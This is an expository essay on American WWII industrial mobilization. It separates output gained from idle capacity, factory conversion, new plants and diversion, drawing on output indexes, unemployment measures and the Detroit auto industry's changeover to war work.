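# Converting Existing Factories and Building New Ones in Emergency Production Ramps

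## Idle capacity, conversion and new plants: the basic distinctions

A production ramp is a rapid, deliberate increase in the output of particular goods, usually in response to an emergency such as a war or epidemic. The largest well-documented one is the American mobilization for the Second World War. The United States made almost no munitions in 1939. By the winter of 1943–44 it was making nearly as many as all its allies and enemies combined, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996).

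A country can increase emergency production by putting idle workers and machines back to work, switching civilian factories to emergency products, building new factories, or getting more out of plants that are already running. Most ramps draw on all four sources at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed. Anyone using the American case to judge what another economy could do needs at least a rough estimate of each contribution, because the other economy may lack one of the sources that the United States had in 1940.

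### One town, one emergency

Alder Falls, an invented town, has two large employers, a stove works and a furniture factory. The stove works has the presses and benches to make 1,000 stoves a week but can sell only 700. Three hundred former stove-makers are out of work. The furniture factory is busy.

The 300 people and the idle presses are examples of slack, which means workers, machines and buildings that could produce but are idle or underused. One measure of slack is capacity utilization, which is actual output as a share of what existing plants could sustainably produce. For the stove works it is 70 percent. Another is the output gap, the percentage by which a whole economy's output falls short of what it could produce at normal full use. If the stove works were the entire economy, the gap would be 30 percent. At full employment, nearly everyone who wants work has it, so new production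 must take workers from existing production.

Now a war begins, and the army orders 300 field stoves a week, which differ from kitchen stoves mainly in their paint. The works calls back its 300 former employees, starts the idle presses and within a few weeks is making 1,000 stoves a week, including the same 700 for civilians. The whole increase comes from idle capacity, so nobody in town goes without anything. But the works is now at full capacity, and filling another order will take resources from some other use.

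The next order is for shell casings. A press that stamps oven doors cannot make them without retooling, which means replacing or rebuilding the machines, the jigs (frames that hold a part steady while a tool works on it) and the dies (shaped blocks that form the metal). The factory keeps its field-stove line, stops making kitchen stoves, spends three months refitting the rest of the building and then makes casings with the same staff. This is conversion, which means switching an existing factory and its staff from one product to another. The town loses 700 kitchen stoves a week from the day refitting begins, three months before the first casing is made.

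Casings need more steel than stoves did, so the government sends the works the steel that the furniture factory had been using for bed frames. Better wages also draw away some of the furniture workers. The factory goes on making furniture, but less of it. Diversion is this movement of labor, materials and plant from civilian to emergency production, which reduces civilian output. Converting a busy factory diverts all of it at once, but a government can also divert a factory's resources piece by piece. In the real American ramp, piecemeal diversion sometimes went wrong and created slack, because some civilian plants lost their materials before any arms contract reached them, and their workers lost their jobs. *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study of past mobilizations for the US government's emergency planners, gives the contemporary term for this, "priorities unemployment".

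Somebody also has to fill the casings with explosive, preferably away from town, so the government buys a pasture five miles out and builds a loading plant there. This is a greenfield plant, a new factory on a site with no existing production. Building it doesn't shut down any existing production line, but it requires builders, steel and machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes and presses, that shape metal parts and that every maker of other machines depends on), and the plant produces nothing until it is finished. Hacker (2025) reports in *Arsenal of Democracy* that American builders in the early 1940s took nine months on average to build a shell-loading plant. That was fast, since no British ordnance plant had been built in under a year.

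The loading plant also needs workers. The 300 unemployed are back at the stove works, so the plant must hire people who already have jobs or people who had not been looking for one, such as housewives, students and the retired. Whether the second group counts as slack is debatable, because they were not statistically unemployed but could have been producing. The answer makes a large difference for the United States, where the labor force grew from 54.5 million in 1940 to 64.6 million in 1945, according to the official history *Postlude to War*.

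The last source of extra output is better use of the same people and machines. A year later, the casings line makes a fifth more because the staff know the job and a foreman has moved two presses closer together. Learning by doing is the fall in labor or cost per unit as a plant gains experience with a product. Economists track the broader effect of better methods through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

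### Where the categories blur

Real cases are less clear-cut than Alder Falls, and Reed and colleagues find that there is often little clear distinction between converting a factory and building one. A truck plant that switches to army trucks may only have to change the paint color. More often, the firm has to clear out the building. The president of General Motors described converting one of its factories during the war: "you move everything out and start with blank space." Some of the old machines could be reused, depending on the product, but most of the new line consisted of new, special-purpose machines. Such a plant is a conversion in that the firm kept its building, workers, engineers and suppliers, but it needed close to as many new machine tools as a new plant would.

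New plants are also sometimes mistaken for conversions. Chrysler's wartime tank factory often appears in lists of famous conversions, but it was newly built, and Reed and colleagues accept the word only in the sense that the government borrowed the company's managers. The Army's ammunition program borrowed managers in the same way. It produced more than 60 government-owned factories run by private companies, most of which had never handled munitions. Hacker notes that Quaker Oats, the paint maker Sherwin-Williams and Procter & Gamble all ran plants that filled bombs and shells, because the Army chose operators chiefly for good management and sound finances. International Silver, a Connecticut tableware firm, instead turned its own works over to bazooka parts, bomb casings and shells. All of these companies could loosely be said to have "converted to war production", but only International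 Silver gave up space in its own factory to do it.

Conversion and the use of idle capacity also overlap. The Great Depression had cut American manufacturing output by a third, and much of that capacity was still idle when the war began, as Hacker points out. When a firm that had run at half capacity for years took an arms contract, some of the capacity it brought to the war effort had been producing nothing, so counting all its war output as lost civilian production would overstate the loss.

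The sorting rule from here on goes by the building, and then by what the building was doing just before the emergency:

- If the building did not exist, its output counts as coming from a new plant, whoever manages it. An extra hall beside an old factory counts too, although strictly speaking it is not greenfield.
- If the building was in use for a civilian product, its output counts as conversion, even if every machine inside is new.
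- If the building, or part of it, stood idle, that share counts as slack.
- Workers go in a separate column. Those who had been unemployed are slack, and those who left another job are diversion.

By this rule, the Chrysler tank factory and the Quaker Oats loading plant are new plants, while International Silver and the emptied General Motors factory are conversions. Classifying plants this way hides how much new machinery went into the conversions and leaves out the managers and suppliers that old firms lent to new sites. If plants were sorted by the value of their machines, many conversions would count as new plants. The building is still a more practical basis, because its address, date and past use can usually be found, whereas the origin of every lathe is much harder to establish.

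### The American ramp in outline

British and French orders, above all for aircraft, had begun to revive American arms suppliers in the late 1930s. The ramp itself began in June 1940, the month France fell, when the Army adopted a $6 billion program to equip 1.2 million men and to build factories that could supply four million. In August the government founded the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), a state company that financed and owned new war plants and leased them to firms. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. The following month a new agency, the War Production Board (WPB), took over direction of industrial production, and in February 1942 civilian car production stopped. According to Hacker's chronology, the main phase of plant construction ended in the summer of 1942. Munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor and three and a half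 years after the June 1940 program.

The table shows US Federal Reserve indexes of output in eight industries over those years, as reproduced by Reed and colleagues. Each industry's 1939 output equals 100.

| Industry | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 100 | 140 | 423 | 2167 | 3803 | 2033 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 245 | 630 | 1706 | 2842 | 2805 |
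| Aluminum | 100 | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
| Industrial chemicals | 100 | 127 | 175 | 238 | 306 | 337 |
| Steel | 100 | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |
| Furniture | 100 | 110 | 136 | 133 | 139 | 135 |
| Manufactured food | 100 | 105 | 118 | 124 | 134 | 141 |
| Clothing | 100 | 97 | 112 | 104 | 100 | 95 |

An index of this kind shows growth but not size. Explosives rose 38-fold partly because they started from so little. In July 1940 the whole country could make 12 tons of TNT a day, while a single wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125. The aircraft industry also started small. It employed fewer than 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million at its peak in late 1943, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944). Steel only doubled, but the industry was already very large.

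The timing also differed. Steel output had made about 70 percent of its eventual gain by 1941, before the country was at war, while roughly four-fifths of the gain in aircraft output came after 1941. This is what one would expect if steelmakers could restart idle furnaces while aircraft makers had to wait for floor space and tools, though the indexes alone cannot prove it.

The table shows that Americans made 28 times as many aircraft in 1943 as in 1939, and just as much clothing as they had in 1939. Gropman puts the growth of gross national product between 1939 and 1944 at 52 percent and notes that consumer spending also rose, which happened in no other country at war. Civilians gave up more than these figures suggest. The table omits cars, refrigerators and washing machines, which the government stopped firms from making, and its index of clothing output presumably counts uniforms as well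 as suits. The country also began with a great deal of slack, with five million Americans still unemployed at the end of 1941.

### Why the source of the speed matters

Slack is the quickest and cheapest source, and a country can use it only once. The other sources differ in how much they cost and when those costs fall. Reed and colleagues rank the sources by how much they disturb the economy, from least to most: fuller use of existing arms plants, other idle resources, new plants, conversion, and diversion. Building a factory disturbs the economy less than converting one because it does not reduce the supply of consumer goods.

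However, this ranking depends on having spare builders and steel, which the United States no longer had by 1942. Estimates of that year's military and industrial construction program ran as high as $20 billion, which the country could not have carried out without cutting war production. From 1940 to 1942, it spent $38 billion on construction and produced $43 billion worth of military goods. When builders and steel are scarce, a new plant competes with weapons production for materials, and it produces no weapons of its own for the first year or so.

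If idle workers and machines supplied most of the increase in American production from 1940 to 1943, those years are a poor guide to what a fully employed economy could do. They are a much better guide if most of the increase came from new plants and better methods, at least for a country that can find the machine tools and is willing to wait.

The United States in late 2026 is closer to the fully employed case, but the indicators are mixed. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet industry used only 76.4 percent of its capacity in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026), about the same as the 75.7 percent reported for December 2025 in the St. Louis Fed's *Capacity Utilization* (2026).

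The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization* notes define capacity as the most that a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime, assuming it can get enough inputs to run its equipment. Workers are one of those inputs, so the unused 24 percent of American industrial capacity is spare equipment, and there may be no one to run it. The equipment may also be the wrong kind for an emergency. If an expansion driven by advanced AI began in such an economy, there would be some spare equipment but few spare workers. Unless the AI could do the missing workers' jobs, the expansion would have to rely on conversion, new plants and higher productivity much sooner than the United States did in 1940.

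## Idle workers and idle machines in the United States, 1939–1941

When the American ramp began in June 1940, the country was producing about 17 percent less than it could have at normal full use. By the last quarter of 1941 the shortfall had disappeared. These estimates come from *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41* (Gordon and Krenn, 2010), which compiles new quarterly figures because annual averages hide how much changed during 1941.

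### How large the gap was and when it closed

Nobody can observe potential output directly. Gordon and Krenn define it as what the economy could produce under normal peacetime conditions, and they estimate it from years that seem to have been neither slumps nor unsustainable booms: 1913, 1924, 1928, 1950 and 1954. They assume that potential output equaled actual output in those years and grew at a constant percentage rate between each of those years and the next. Their estimate for the Depression and the war is therefore a single smooth curve from 1928 to 1950. They left out 1941 because whether it was a normal year was one of the questions they wanted to answer.

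The usual alternative is a statistical filter that treats any movement in output lasting longer than about eight years as a change in the trend. The Depression lasted longer than that, so the filter wrongly counts much of the slump as a loss of capacity. It implies that the economy's ability to produce fell by 25 percent between 1927 and 1932, even though the working-age population was growing and technology was improving. The share of Americans with jobs also rose and fell closely with the output gap measured from Gordon and Krenn's smooth curve, but had almost no relation to the gap measured from the filter's trend.

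The table gives the paper's results as percentages of potential output, with some calculated from its other figures. A negative gap means output was above potential, its normal full level.

| Quarter | Government spending | Private spending | Total output | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 1939 | 12.7 | 65.4 | 78.1 | 21.9 |
| April–June 1940 | 11.5 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 17.3 |
| October–December 1941 | 25.6 | 75.7 | 101.3 | −1.3 |

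Only about a fifth of the 1939 gap had closed by the spring of 1940, and the rest closed in the next six quarters. Gordon and Krenn jokingly date the full recovery to exactly October 8, 1941, but the true date is uncertain. They think their estimate of potential output is more likely to be too high than too low, because firms invested very little in the 1930s and potential output may have grown more slowly in that decade than the smooth curve assumes. In that case, the economy had less room to grow in 1941 than the table suggests, and the slack ran out sooner.

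### Why the spending multiplier fell

A spending multiplier is the change in a country's total output divided by the change in government spending that caused it. If the Army orders $1 billion of trucks, output rises by the value of the trucks, and the people who make them spend part of their wages on shoes and radios. If the shoe and radio factories have idle capacity, they produce more too, and total output might rise by $1.8 billion, for a multiplier of 1.8. If those factories are already at capacity, the extra wages mainly raise prices, and the trucks may use steel that would otherwise have gone into cars. A multiplier below 1 means private output shrank as government spending grew.

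Gordon and Krenn estimate a multiplier of 1.80 from the spring of 1940 to the second quarter of 1941, and 0.88 when they extend the period to the end of 1941. Each extra dollar of government spending came with 80 cents more private output in the shorter period and 12 cents less in the longer one. Since the longer period includes the favorable first year, the spending added after mid-1941 must have raised output by less than 88 cents on the dollar.

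These figures separate the effect of military spending from growth that would have happened anyway. They come from a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. The model covers government spending, private spending and three measures of money and interest rates, with data from 1920 to the third quarter of 1941. Its forecast from the spring of 1940 represents an economy without the unexpected rise in military spending. The multiplier is the extra output that the rise produced, relative to that forecast, divided by the extra spending.

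Defense production squeezed private investment in late 1941 by taking up factories and materials. Private investment fell from 14.4 percent of potential output in the third quarter to 12.7 percent in the fourth. That autumn, officials ordered carmakers to cut production by half, and in October they halted nonessential construction to save materials for defense projects. Higher interest rates, which economists often expect from government borrowing, can't explain the decline, because the Federal Reserve's discount rate, at which it lends to banks, stayed at 1.0 percent throughout. Part of the decline is only bookkeeping, because when the government paid for a company's new arms plant, the national accounts recorded the plant as government spending.

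It is fairly certain that the multiplier fell below 1, but much less certain how high it had been. In a revision under the same title, Gordon and Krenn (2014) repeated the calculation with quarterly data that another economist, Valerie Ramey, had compiled independently. For the period to mid-1941, Ramey's data gave a multiplier of 3.2 and their own gave 1.8, so they settled on an average of 2.5. For the period to the end of 1941, both sets of data gave 0.9.

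### Spare workers and full factories

In December 1939 a woman in Pittsburgh was startled to see smoke billowing behind her house. She had not known a steel mill was there, because it had been idle for ten years. Gordon and Krenn take this story from a history of wartime industry, and the national figures fit it. Steelmakers used only 39.6 percent of their capacity in 1938, 82.1 percent in 1940 and 97.3 percent in 1941. Over the next three years the rate stayed between 95.5 and 98.1 percent. The industry had therefore used up its slack before Pearl Harbor, and any later growth in tonnage had to come from additional capacity.

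Some idle buildings needed refitting before production could start. Continental Motors, a nearly defunct car company with a large vacant factory, signed a contract in September 1940 to redesign an aircraft engine to fit into a tank. The federal government paid for the whole refit. The building counts as idle capacity, but much of the equipment for the new job had to come from elsewhere.

Aluminum ran short in 1941 because warplanes consist almost entirely of it. *Fortune* magazine reported in May that makers of trains, kettles, zippers and outboard motors had to manage with whatever the aircraft builders left over. In July Leon Henderson, who ran the federal price-control office, warned that businesses faced bankruptcy when their aluminum supply suddenly stopped. Makers of machine tools had been working close to capacity since the spring of 1940. The National Bureau of Economic Research's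 summary of Gordon and Krenn's *The End of the Great Depression* (2011) puts iron, steel and durable goods of all types at 100 percent of capacity by June 1941. That may be too sweeping, because Gordon and Krenn write that steel is the only important industry for which they could match production with capacity, and their evidence for the others consists mostly of press reports.

Many people still lacked regular jobs in 1941. Unemployment averaged 9.9 percent that year by the official measure, and 3.9 percent of the labor force held government relief jobs. Gordon and Krenn conclude that the economy had split in two, with too few factories to fill its orders even though many workers lacked jobs. Prices and incomes also changed as one would expect if goods were scarcer than workers. The general price level rose by 9.3 percent in the year to the last quarter of 1941, while employees' share of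 national income fell from 65.7 percent in 1939 to 62.0 percent in 1941.

The Army built its training camps in the winter of 1940–41 amid acute shortages, even though labor was plentiful. The work took about 400,000 construction workers. Private construction had been weak for years, so the country as a whole could spare these workers and most of the materials. But boilers, furnaces and laundry machines were scarce. One camp manager who couldn't get boilers rented four railroad locomotives and connected them to the heating pipes. Near the camps, private builders also found it almost impossible to hire a carpenter or a plumber.

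The federal Bureau of Employment Security reported that material shortages displaced workers in consumer-goods industries in 1941, and that more women then registered at public job offices. Some of that year's unemployment was therefore "priorities unemployment" rather than left over from the Depression.

### Counting relief workers

How many workers were idle depends on whether people in relief jobs count as unemployed. Federal programs such as the Works Progress Administration hired people who had no other work, mostly to build public works at low pay. The official unemployment series counts them as unemployed. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, called this a major conceptual error, since these people had jobs. Counting them as employed lowers the unemployment rate for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points.

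The table shows both versions. The 1939 figures are rough and come from the Cato Institute, and the lower range for 1940 is the official rate minus Darby's 4 to 7 percentage points.

| | Start of 1939 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief workers counted as unemployed | about 17% | 14.6% | 9.9% |
| Relief workers counted as employed | about 12% | 7.6–10.6% | 6.0% |

In a labor force of about 55 million, the two rates for 1941 correspond to roughly 5.4 million and 3.3 million unemployed people. The same difference in definition may explain why estimates of unemployment at the time of Pearl Harbor disagree. The Cato Institute gives 3.4 million, while the five million in the outline of the ramp above is closer to the official count.

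*Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* (1978), a reply to Darby, rejects the idea that relief work fully displaced other jobs. It describes a labor market in which firms offered too few jobs because they couldn't sell more. If that is right, most relief workers would have been idle without the programs.

Darby's version is closer to modern practice and better for judging how many people were looking for work. For an emergency ramp, the number who could move into arms production without much loss elsewhere matters more. Gordon and Krenn note that relief workers eagerly took better-paid private jobs once these appeared. The official series is therefore the better measure of slack for this purpose, though it overstates slack slightly because the relief projects were also producing something.

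Counting people also misses those who had jobs but worked short hours. At the start of 1939, American adults were working four-fifths as many hours as in 1929, according to the Cato Institute. The Independent Institute puts total hours worked at 6 percent below the 1929 level in 1940 and 3 percent above it in 1941, a rise of almost 10 percent in one year. But the population had grown by 11.6 million since 1929, so hours per person were still lower than before the Depression.

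### Labor reserves after 1941

The output gap closed in late 1941, but output continued to rise. *Postlude to War* puts national output at $34 billion in the last quarter of 1941 and $52 billion in the second quarter of 1945, although inflation accounts for part of the increase. Output could exceed its estimated potential because the estimate was based on peacetime work habits, which the war changed.

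Gordon and Krenn's 2014 revision compares the labor force in 1940 and 1944. All figures are in millions of people.

| | Change, 1940–1944 |
|---|---|
| Total labor force, including the armed forces | +10.0 |
| Armed forces | +11.0 |
| Civilian labor force | −1.0 |
| Unemployed, including relief workers | −7.5 |
| Civilian employment | +6.4 |

From 1940 to 1944, the number of Americans in uniform or civilian work rose by 17.4 million. In net terms, 7.5 million of that increase came from unemployment or relief, about a third of it from relief jobs, and the rest came from newcomers to the labor force. The armed forces grew by more than the labor force did, but civilian employment could still grow because so many people left unemployment or relief.

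The official unemployment rate of 14.6 percent for 1940 corresponds to about 8 million people. By 1944 that number had fallen by 7.5 million, leaving around half a million unemployed, or roughly 1 percent of the labor force.

Women were the largest identifiable group among the newcomers. Between December 1941 and November 1943, the number of women working or looking for work rose by 2.5 to 2.9 million, depending on the version of the census estimates. That was between two-fifths and one-half of the growth in the whole labor force, including the armed forces. The other newcomers included students who left school to work, retired people who returned to work, and young adults who would have started working in those years anyway.

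Not all of these people should be counted as slack. A homemaker who took a job in a shipyard had been cooking and looking after children, which official output figures leave out. A student who left school gave up training that might have been useful later. More importantly, an economy at full employment has no unemployed workers to call on in an emergency, but it still has homemakers, students and retired people. They are better described as a labor reserve than as slack. The exceptions are people who had wanted work in the 1930s but had given up looking. They were slack even though the statistics didn't count them as unemployed, and nobody knows how many of the newcomers were in this group.

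Farm workers who moved to factories count as diverted labor, except for those the farms could spare. Some farms could probably spare workers, since manufactured food output kept rising through 1944.

Longer hours were partly a use of slack and partly extra effort. When a factory on short time returned to its normal week, it was using slack. Hours beyond the normal week were extra effort, which is also possible in a fully employed country. Moving from 40 to 48 hours a week gives 20 percent more labor without adding workers or machines, at least until workers tire.

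Extra shifts add machine time, but they require another crew. By January 1941, machine-tool factories were running around the clock, seven days a week. A plant that normally works one shift has unused machine time at night in good times as well as bad, so this reserve doesn't count as slack. A country that has run out of workers can make little use of it unless it can draw workers from other jobs or from outside the labor force.

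### Whether recovery came before the war orders

Some economists deny that military spending did much to close the gap. In *What Ended the Great Depression?*, Romer (1991) attributes nearly all of the recovery before 1942 to growth in the money supply. After the United States devalued the dollar in 1933, gold flowed in, and more followed as Europeans moved their wealth away from the threat of war. The additional money lowered inflation-adjusted interest rates, which encouraged investment and purchases of durable goods.

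Romer estimates the effects of monetary and fiscal policy from the recessions of 1921 and 1938, both of which followed a sharp tightening of policy. Applied to the recovery, these estimates imply that output in 1942 would have been almost 50 percent lower if the money supply had grown only at its normal pace. Fiscal policy had almost no effect on the recovery before 1942.

She estimates that output was still 26 percent below its trend in 1937 and returned to it only in 1942, slightly later than Gordon and Krenn think, so she does not claim that the slack had disappeared before the war orders arrived. She and Gordon and Krenn disagree about what put the idle resources back to work.

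Romer's method can detect little effect of military spending on output in 1940 and 1941. It measures fiscal policy by changes in the federal deficit and assumes that each change affects output a year later, so the orders of 1941 can't affect output until 1942. The deficit is also a poor measure of the size of the orders, because higher tax rates and a growing economy raised revenue in 1941 and offset part of the increase in spending. Romer also tried a fiscal multiplier about ten times as large, taken from a model that the Federal Reserve used, and still found an effect of only 1 percent on output in 1941. But that test kept the same deficit measure and one-year delay.

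The best evidence against a purely monetary explanation comes from Gordon and Krenn. The money supply grew at an annual rate of 11.0 percent from early 1939 to the spring of 1940 and 11.5 percent from then until the end of 1941, while annual growth in national output in current prices rose from 8.3 to 22.2 percent. Something other than money must have changed in mid-1940, and the arms program is the obvious candidate.

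Gordon and Krenn agree with Romer that money drove the recovery up to that point. For the whole period from early 1939 to late 1941, they attribute 89 percent of the recovery to fiscal policy and 34 percent to monetary policy, with other factors subtracting 23 percent. The 89 percent figure is less reliable than the comparison of growth rates, because it falls to 28 percent when their model's data end one quarter earlier.

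J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that the economy had made up more than five-sixths of the output lost in the Depression, relative to trend, before the government took control of it for the war. They doubted that the war caused any of the recovery before 1942, because neither the federal deficit nor the trade surplus had become large. Their estimate of how far the economy had recovered by Pearl Harbor is compatible with Gordon and Krenn's, but their explanation overlooks the 18 months of rearmament before the attack. Federal defense spending rose from $2.5 billion in 1940 to $14.3 billion in 1941, when $1 billion was roughly 1 percent of national output. Gordon and Krenn summarize a 1994 article by J. R. Vernon, which found that about 40 percent of the recovery took place in 1941 alone.

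On any of these accounts, the ramp began with substantial slack. Between the spring of 1940 and the end of 1941, output rose by 18.6 percent of potential. Government spending accounted for 14.1 points and private spending for 4.5, so about three-quarters of the regained output went to the government, almost all of it for defense. If Gordon and Krenn are right, most of the workers and machines used would otherwise have stayed idle, and civilians gave up little for the arms until the second half of 1941. If Romer is right, easy money would have put many of them to work on civilian goods, so Americans gave up an imminent recovery in living standards. Either way, the slack was largely gone by Pearl Harbor, before most of the increase in aircraft production.

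## Converting civilian factories

Once the slack was gone, more arms had to come from converting factories that made other goods or from building new ones. The most promising factories to convert belonged to the car industry, which employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million vehicles in 1940. None of the car companies had been making military equipment before 1939, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history of the industry's conversion. By July 1942 almost all of the industry's work was for the war, but much of it was planned for buildings that had never held a car production line.

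### Changing over a factory

Most conversions took between a few weeks and "a good many months", according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion* (1942), a government booklet that urged Americans to support the change. The timings for individual steps come from different plants.

Before converting an industry's factories, the War Production Board had to decide how much civilian production to stop. The head of its industry branches described the method to trade-press editors in a February 1942 talk, printed in the Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). His staff estimated the smallest supply of a product that the armed forces and civilians could manage with, and checked how far existing stocks would stretch. Any capacity the industry had beyond this minimum was available for war work. Makers of laundry machines had almost no capacity to spare, because the military alone wanted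 as much equipment as the industry had produced in peacetime.

The timing of the stop also mattered, because workers leave if a firm shuts its old line long before the new one is ready. The same official therefore favored letting a firm with a fixed conversion schedule keep making civilian goods, mainly from materials in stock, until war work could replace them. Few firms had drawn up such a schedule.

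Next, the firm cleared the floor, which produced the "blank space" that the president of General Motors described. Time's *Battle of Detroit* describes companies walling off halls that held huge car-body presses, which were half sunk in concrete and useless for war work. The companies tore out other special-purpose machines, greased them against the rain and left them in parking lots. Chrysler's plans for returning to car production give an idea of the scale. Its president said the company would first have to clear 17 million square feet (about 390 acres) and set up at least 24,000 machine tools, as Time's *autos nine months or two* reported.

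The Office for Emergency Management divided the car industry's facilities into three groups. About a quarter were already making military vehicles, and another quarter were specialized machinery with no war use. The remaining half, roughly, needed extensive retooling, and even after that could not produce anything without additional machines from elsewhere.

General-purpose machines were the easiest to reuse. Typewriter factories had milling and profiling machines, which cut metal to an exact shape. Gunmakers needed the same machines, so officials planned to cut typewriter output and have those factories make small arms. Punch presses, by contrast, were so plentiful that one official loosely estimated the spare capacity at 20 times what he could use. British carmakers converted more easily than American ones because they sold too few cars to justify investing heavily in the single-purpose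 machines that made Detroit so productive in peacetime.

Sometimes a firm could change the product to suit its machines. A maker of handbag frames wanted to produce a loading device for a rapid-fire gun, but the drawings called for a machined casting and he had no milling machine or grinder. He redesigned the device in pressed steel, which halved its weight, and the new version passed the Army's test.

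A firm had to order or build the tools it lacked. According to Wanek, Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to produce aircraft engines. Machine tools of any kind took six to twelve months to arrive. One plant spent 2 million hours of tool-room work getting ready, a year's work for about 1,000 people. A washing-machine company retooled in a third of the usual time because it could use 16 tool shops in the region and workers the city's schools had trained.

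Factories could make their first units before the new production line was ready. Carmakers built their first tanks largely in their tool rooms, the workshops that normally make dies and jigs, while they rearranged the machines on the main floor. The date of a company's first tank is therefore weak evidence of when it could make tanks in quantity.

Workers had to learn new jobs too. Welders from car-body plants needed three to six weeks to qualify for work on stainless-steel aircraft exhausts. Where skilled toolmakers were scarce, factories moved workers into more skilled jobs. Assembly-line workers took over rough tool work, the people who had done that work replaced machinists, and the best machinists concentrated on the most exact jobs. By the start of 1942, schools and colleges had given job training to nearly 3 million people, according to the War Production Board's *Labor in the War*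 (1942), although many of them went to new plants or to factories that were already making arms.

The Office for Emergency Management describes a company that leased a freight-car factory in March 1941 and began making ship parts there in June, three months later. A nearby shipyard assembled the first freighter from these parts before Christmas, about nine months after the lease. By early 1942, perhaps a year after the lease, the two sites had reached a steady rate of one ship a week. The factory had been closed for ten years, so its output counts as slack under the sorting rule. A busy factory would have needed extra time to wind down its existing production.

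Retooling continued even after a line was running. Ford had to make 372 changes to the original design of the B-24 bomber, which required 290,000 hours of retooling labor. To limit the disruption, it built a fixed number of aircraft to one design and saved changes for the next batch.

The wait for machine tools is the longest of these recorded times. A factory that needed mostly new machines to convert faced the same wait as a new plant.

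### Detroit stops making cars

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the United Automobile Workers, proposed converting about half of the car industry to aircraft production. According to the Office for Emergency Management's summary of the plan, Reuther had found that the industry used only half of its capacity over a year. If the companies skipped the annual model change and pooled their equipment, half of the industry could make the usual number of cars while the other half made planes.

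The plan required rival carmakers to share machines, and aircraft manufacturers did not want carmakers in their business. Reed and colleagues report that the aircraft firms agreed to cooperate only after the carmakers promised to stay out of the airplane market after the war. The Air Corps had wanted to give carmakers "educational orders", small contracts that paid a firm to learn how to make a military product. The War Department deferred to the aircraft firms' objections until 1940, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Ford, Chrysler and Hudson did not receive their $11 million in educational orders for heavy bombers until 1941.

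The carmakers had their own reasons to delay conversion. Their sales had almost doubled, from 2 million vehicles in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. A company that converted early risked losing customers to competitors that kept making cars, and the war orders might end before it had recovered what it spent on new equipment. Alfred Sloan of General Motors feared that the company would pay heavily to convert and again to change back, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the industry. General Motors began by giving its divisions military products that resembled their civilian ones while it kept up car production, according to *How an Auto Giant Got Ready for World War II*. In 1940, only 8 percent of the industry's workers did defense work.

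The government negotiated first because it had little power to compel anyone. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, led the Office of Production Management, the War Production Board's predecessor. On April 17, 1941, he met the carmakers and proposed cutting car production by 20 percent for six months from August 1. They settled on cuts of 21.5 percent for General Motors, Ford and Chrysler and 15 percent for medium-sized companies, with small ones exempt. The cuts hardly affected sales because the companies measured them against a year of record output.

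Leon Henderson's price-control office considered this far too little and announced a compulsory 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After the two agencies argued, Knudsen ordered a 43 percent cut for the year from August 1941 to July 1942. Wanek notes that one official history puts the cut at 50 percent, which would match the halving that Gordon and Krenn report.

The bargaining ended after Pearl Harbor. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board decided that carmakers would stop building passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By the end of the year, about 60 such orders had restricted or stopped production of nearly 1,000 consumer goods. The car industry's defense work grew by 46 percent in the two months after the halt, and by July an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was doing defense work.

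The 95.1 percent presumably describes the work that the industry was doing at the time. If so, it shows that car production had ended, but not that arms production had taken over all the factories that once made cars. Suppose a company has 100 workshops, of which 30 make arms and 70 make cars. If it closes all 70 car shops and converts 15 of them to arms, its arms output rises by half and everything it makes is for defense, but 55 workshops are empty. Wanek's account of the whole country suggests that conversion lagged in this way, since war production grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and rapidly only toward the end of the year.

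### The dispute over convertibility

In March 1942 Reuther and C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, argued in front of the press about whether the auto industry had converted as fast as it could. A university archive holds a newspaper account, *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942). The disagreement had begun long before. Early estimates of how much of the industry's plant could be adapted to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the carmakers' own at the low end.

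Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson later testified to the Truman Committee, which investigated the defense program for the Senate, that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate data about their factories early on. He suggested that the government could have converted more of the industry with better figures. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the carmakers misled anyone deliberately. But the committee observed that the companies changed their minds about their factories only when the government's cuts had made it impossible to keep building cars.

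The timing fits Patterson's suspicion, but the carmakers may have believed their low estimates because they had not looked very hard. A company with full order books has little reason to study what else its factory could make until it is forbidden to make its main product.

The carmakers' technical objections were partly right. Large military equipment needed huge buildings with reinforced structures, which few car plants had. Tanks required a completely different factory layout and many more machine tools than cars did. When the carmakers finally converted, much of their machinery was useless and ended up in the parking lots.

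The estimates may vary so widely because some people counted only usable machines, while others also counted buildings, workers and engineers. The Office for Emergency Management's figures in early 1942 could support either a low or a high estimate. Only a quarter of the industry's facilities were doing war work without major changes, but three-quarters were either doing it or could do it after retooling. It is unclear whether the rival estimates were actually based on different definitions.

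An earlier conversion would have helped, though probably less than the high estimates imply. Machine-tool makers were already working close to capacity, so more empty floor space in early 1941 would not by itself have produced many more tanks or engines. The delay probably did more harm by letting carmakers keep using scarce resources. In 1940 they consumed more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, and by continuing to make cars they contributed to the shortages of materials and machine tools that held back arms plants.

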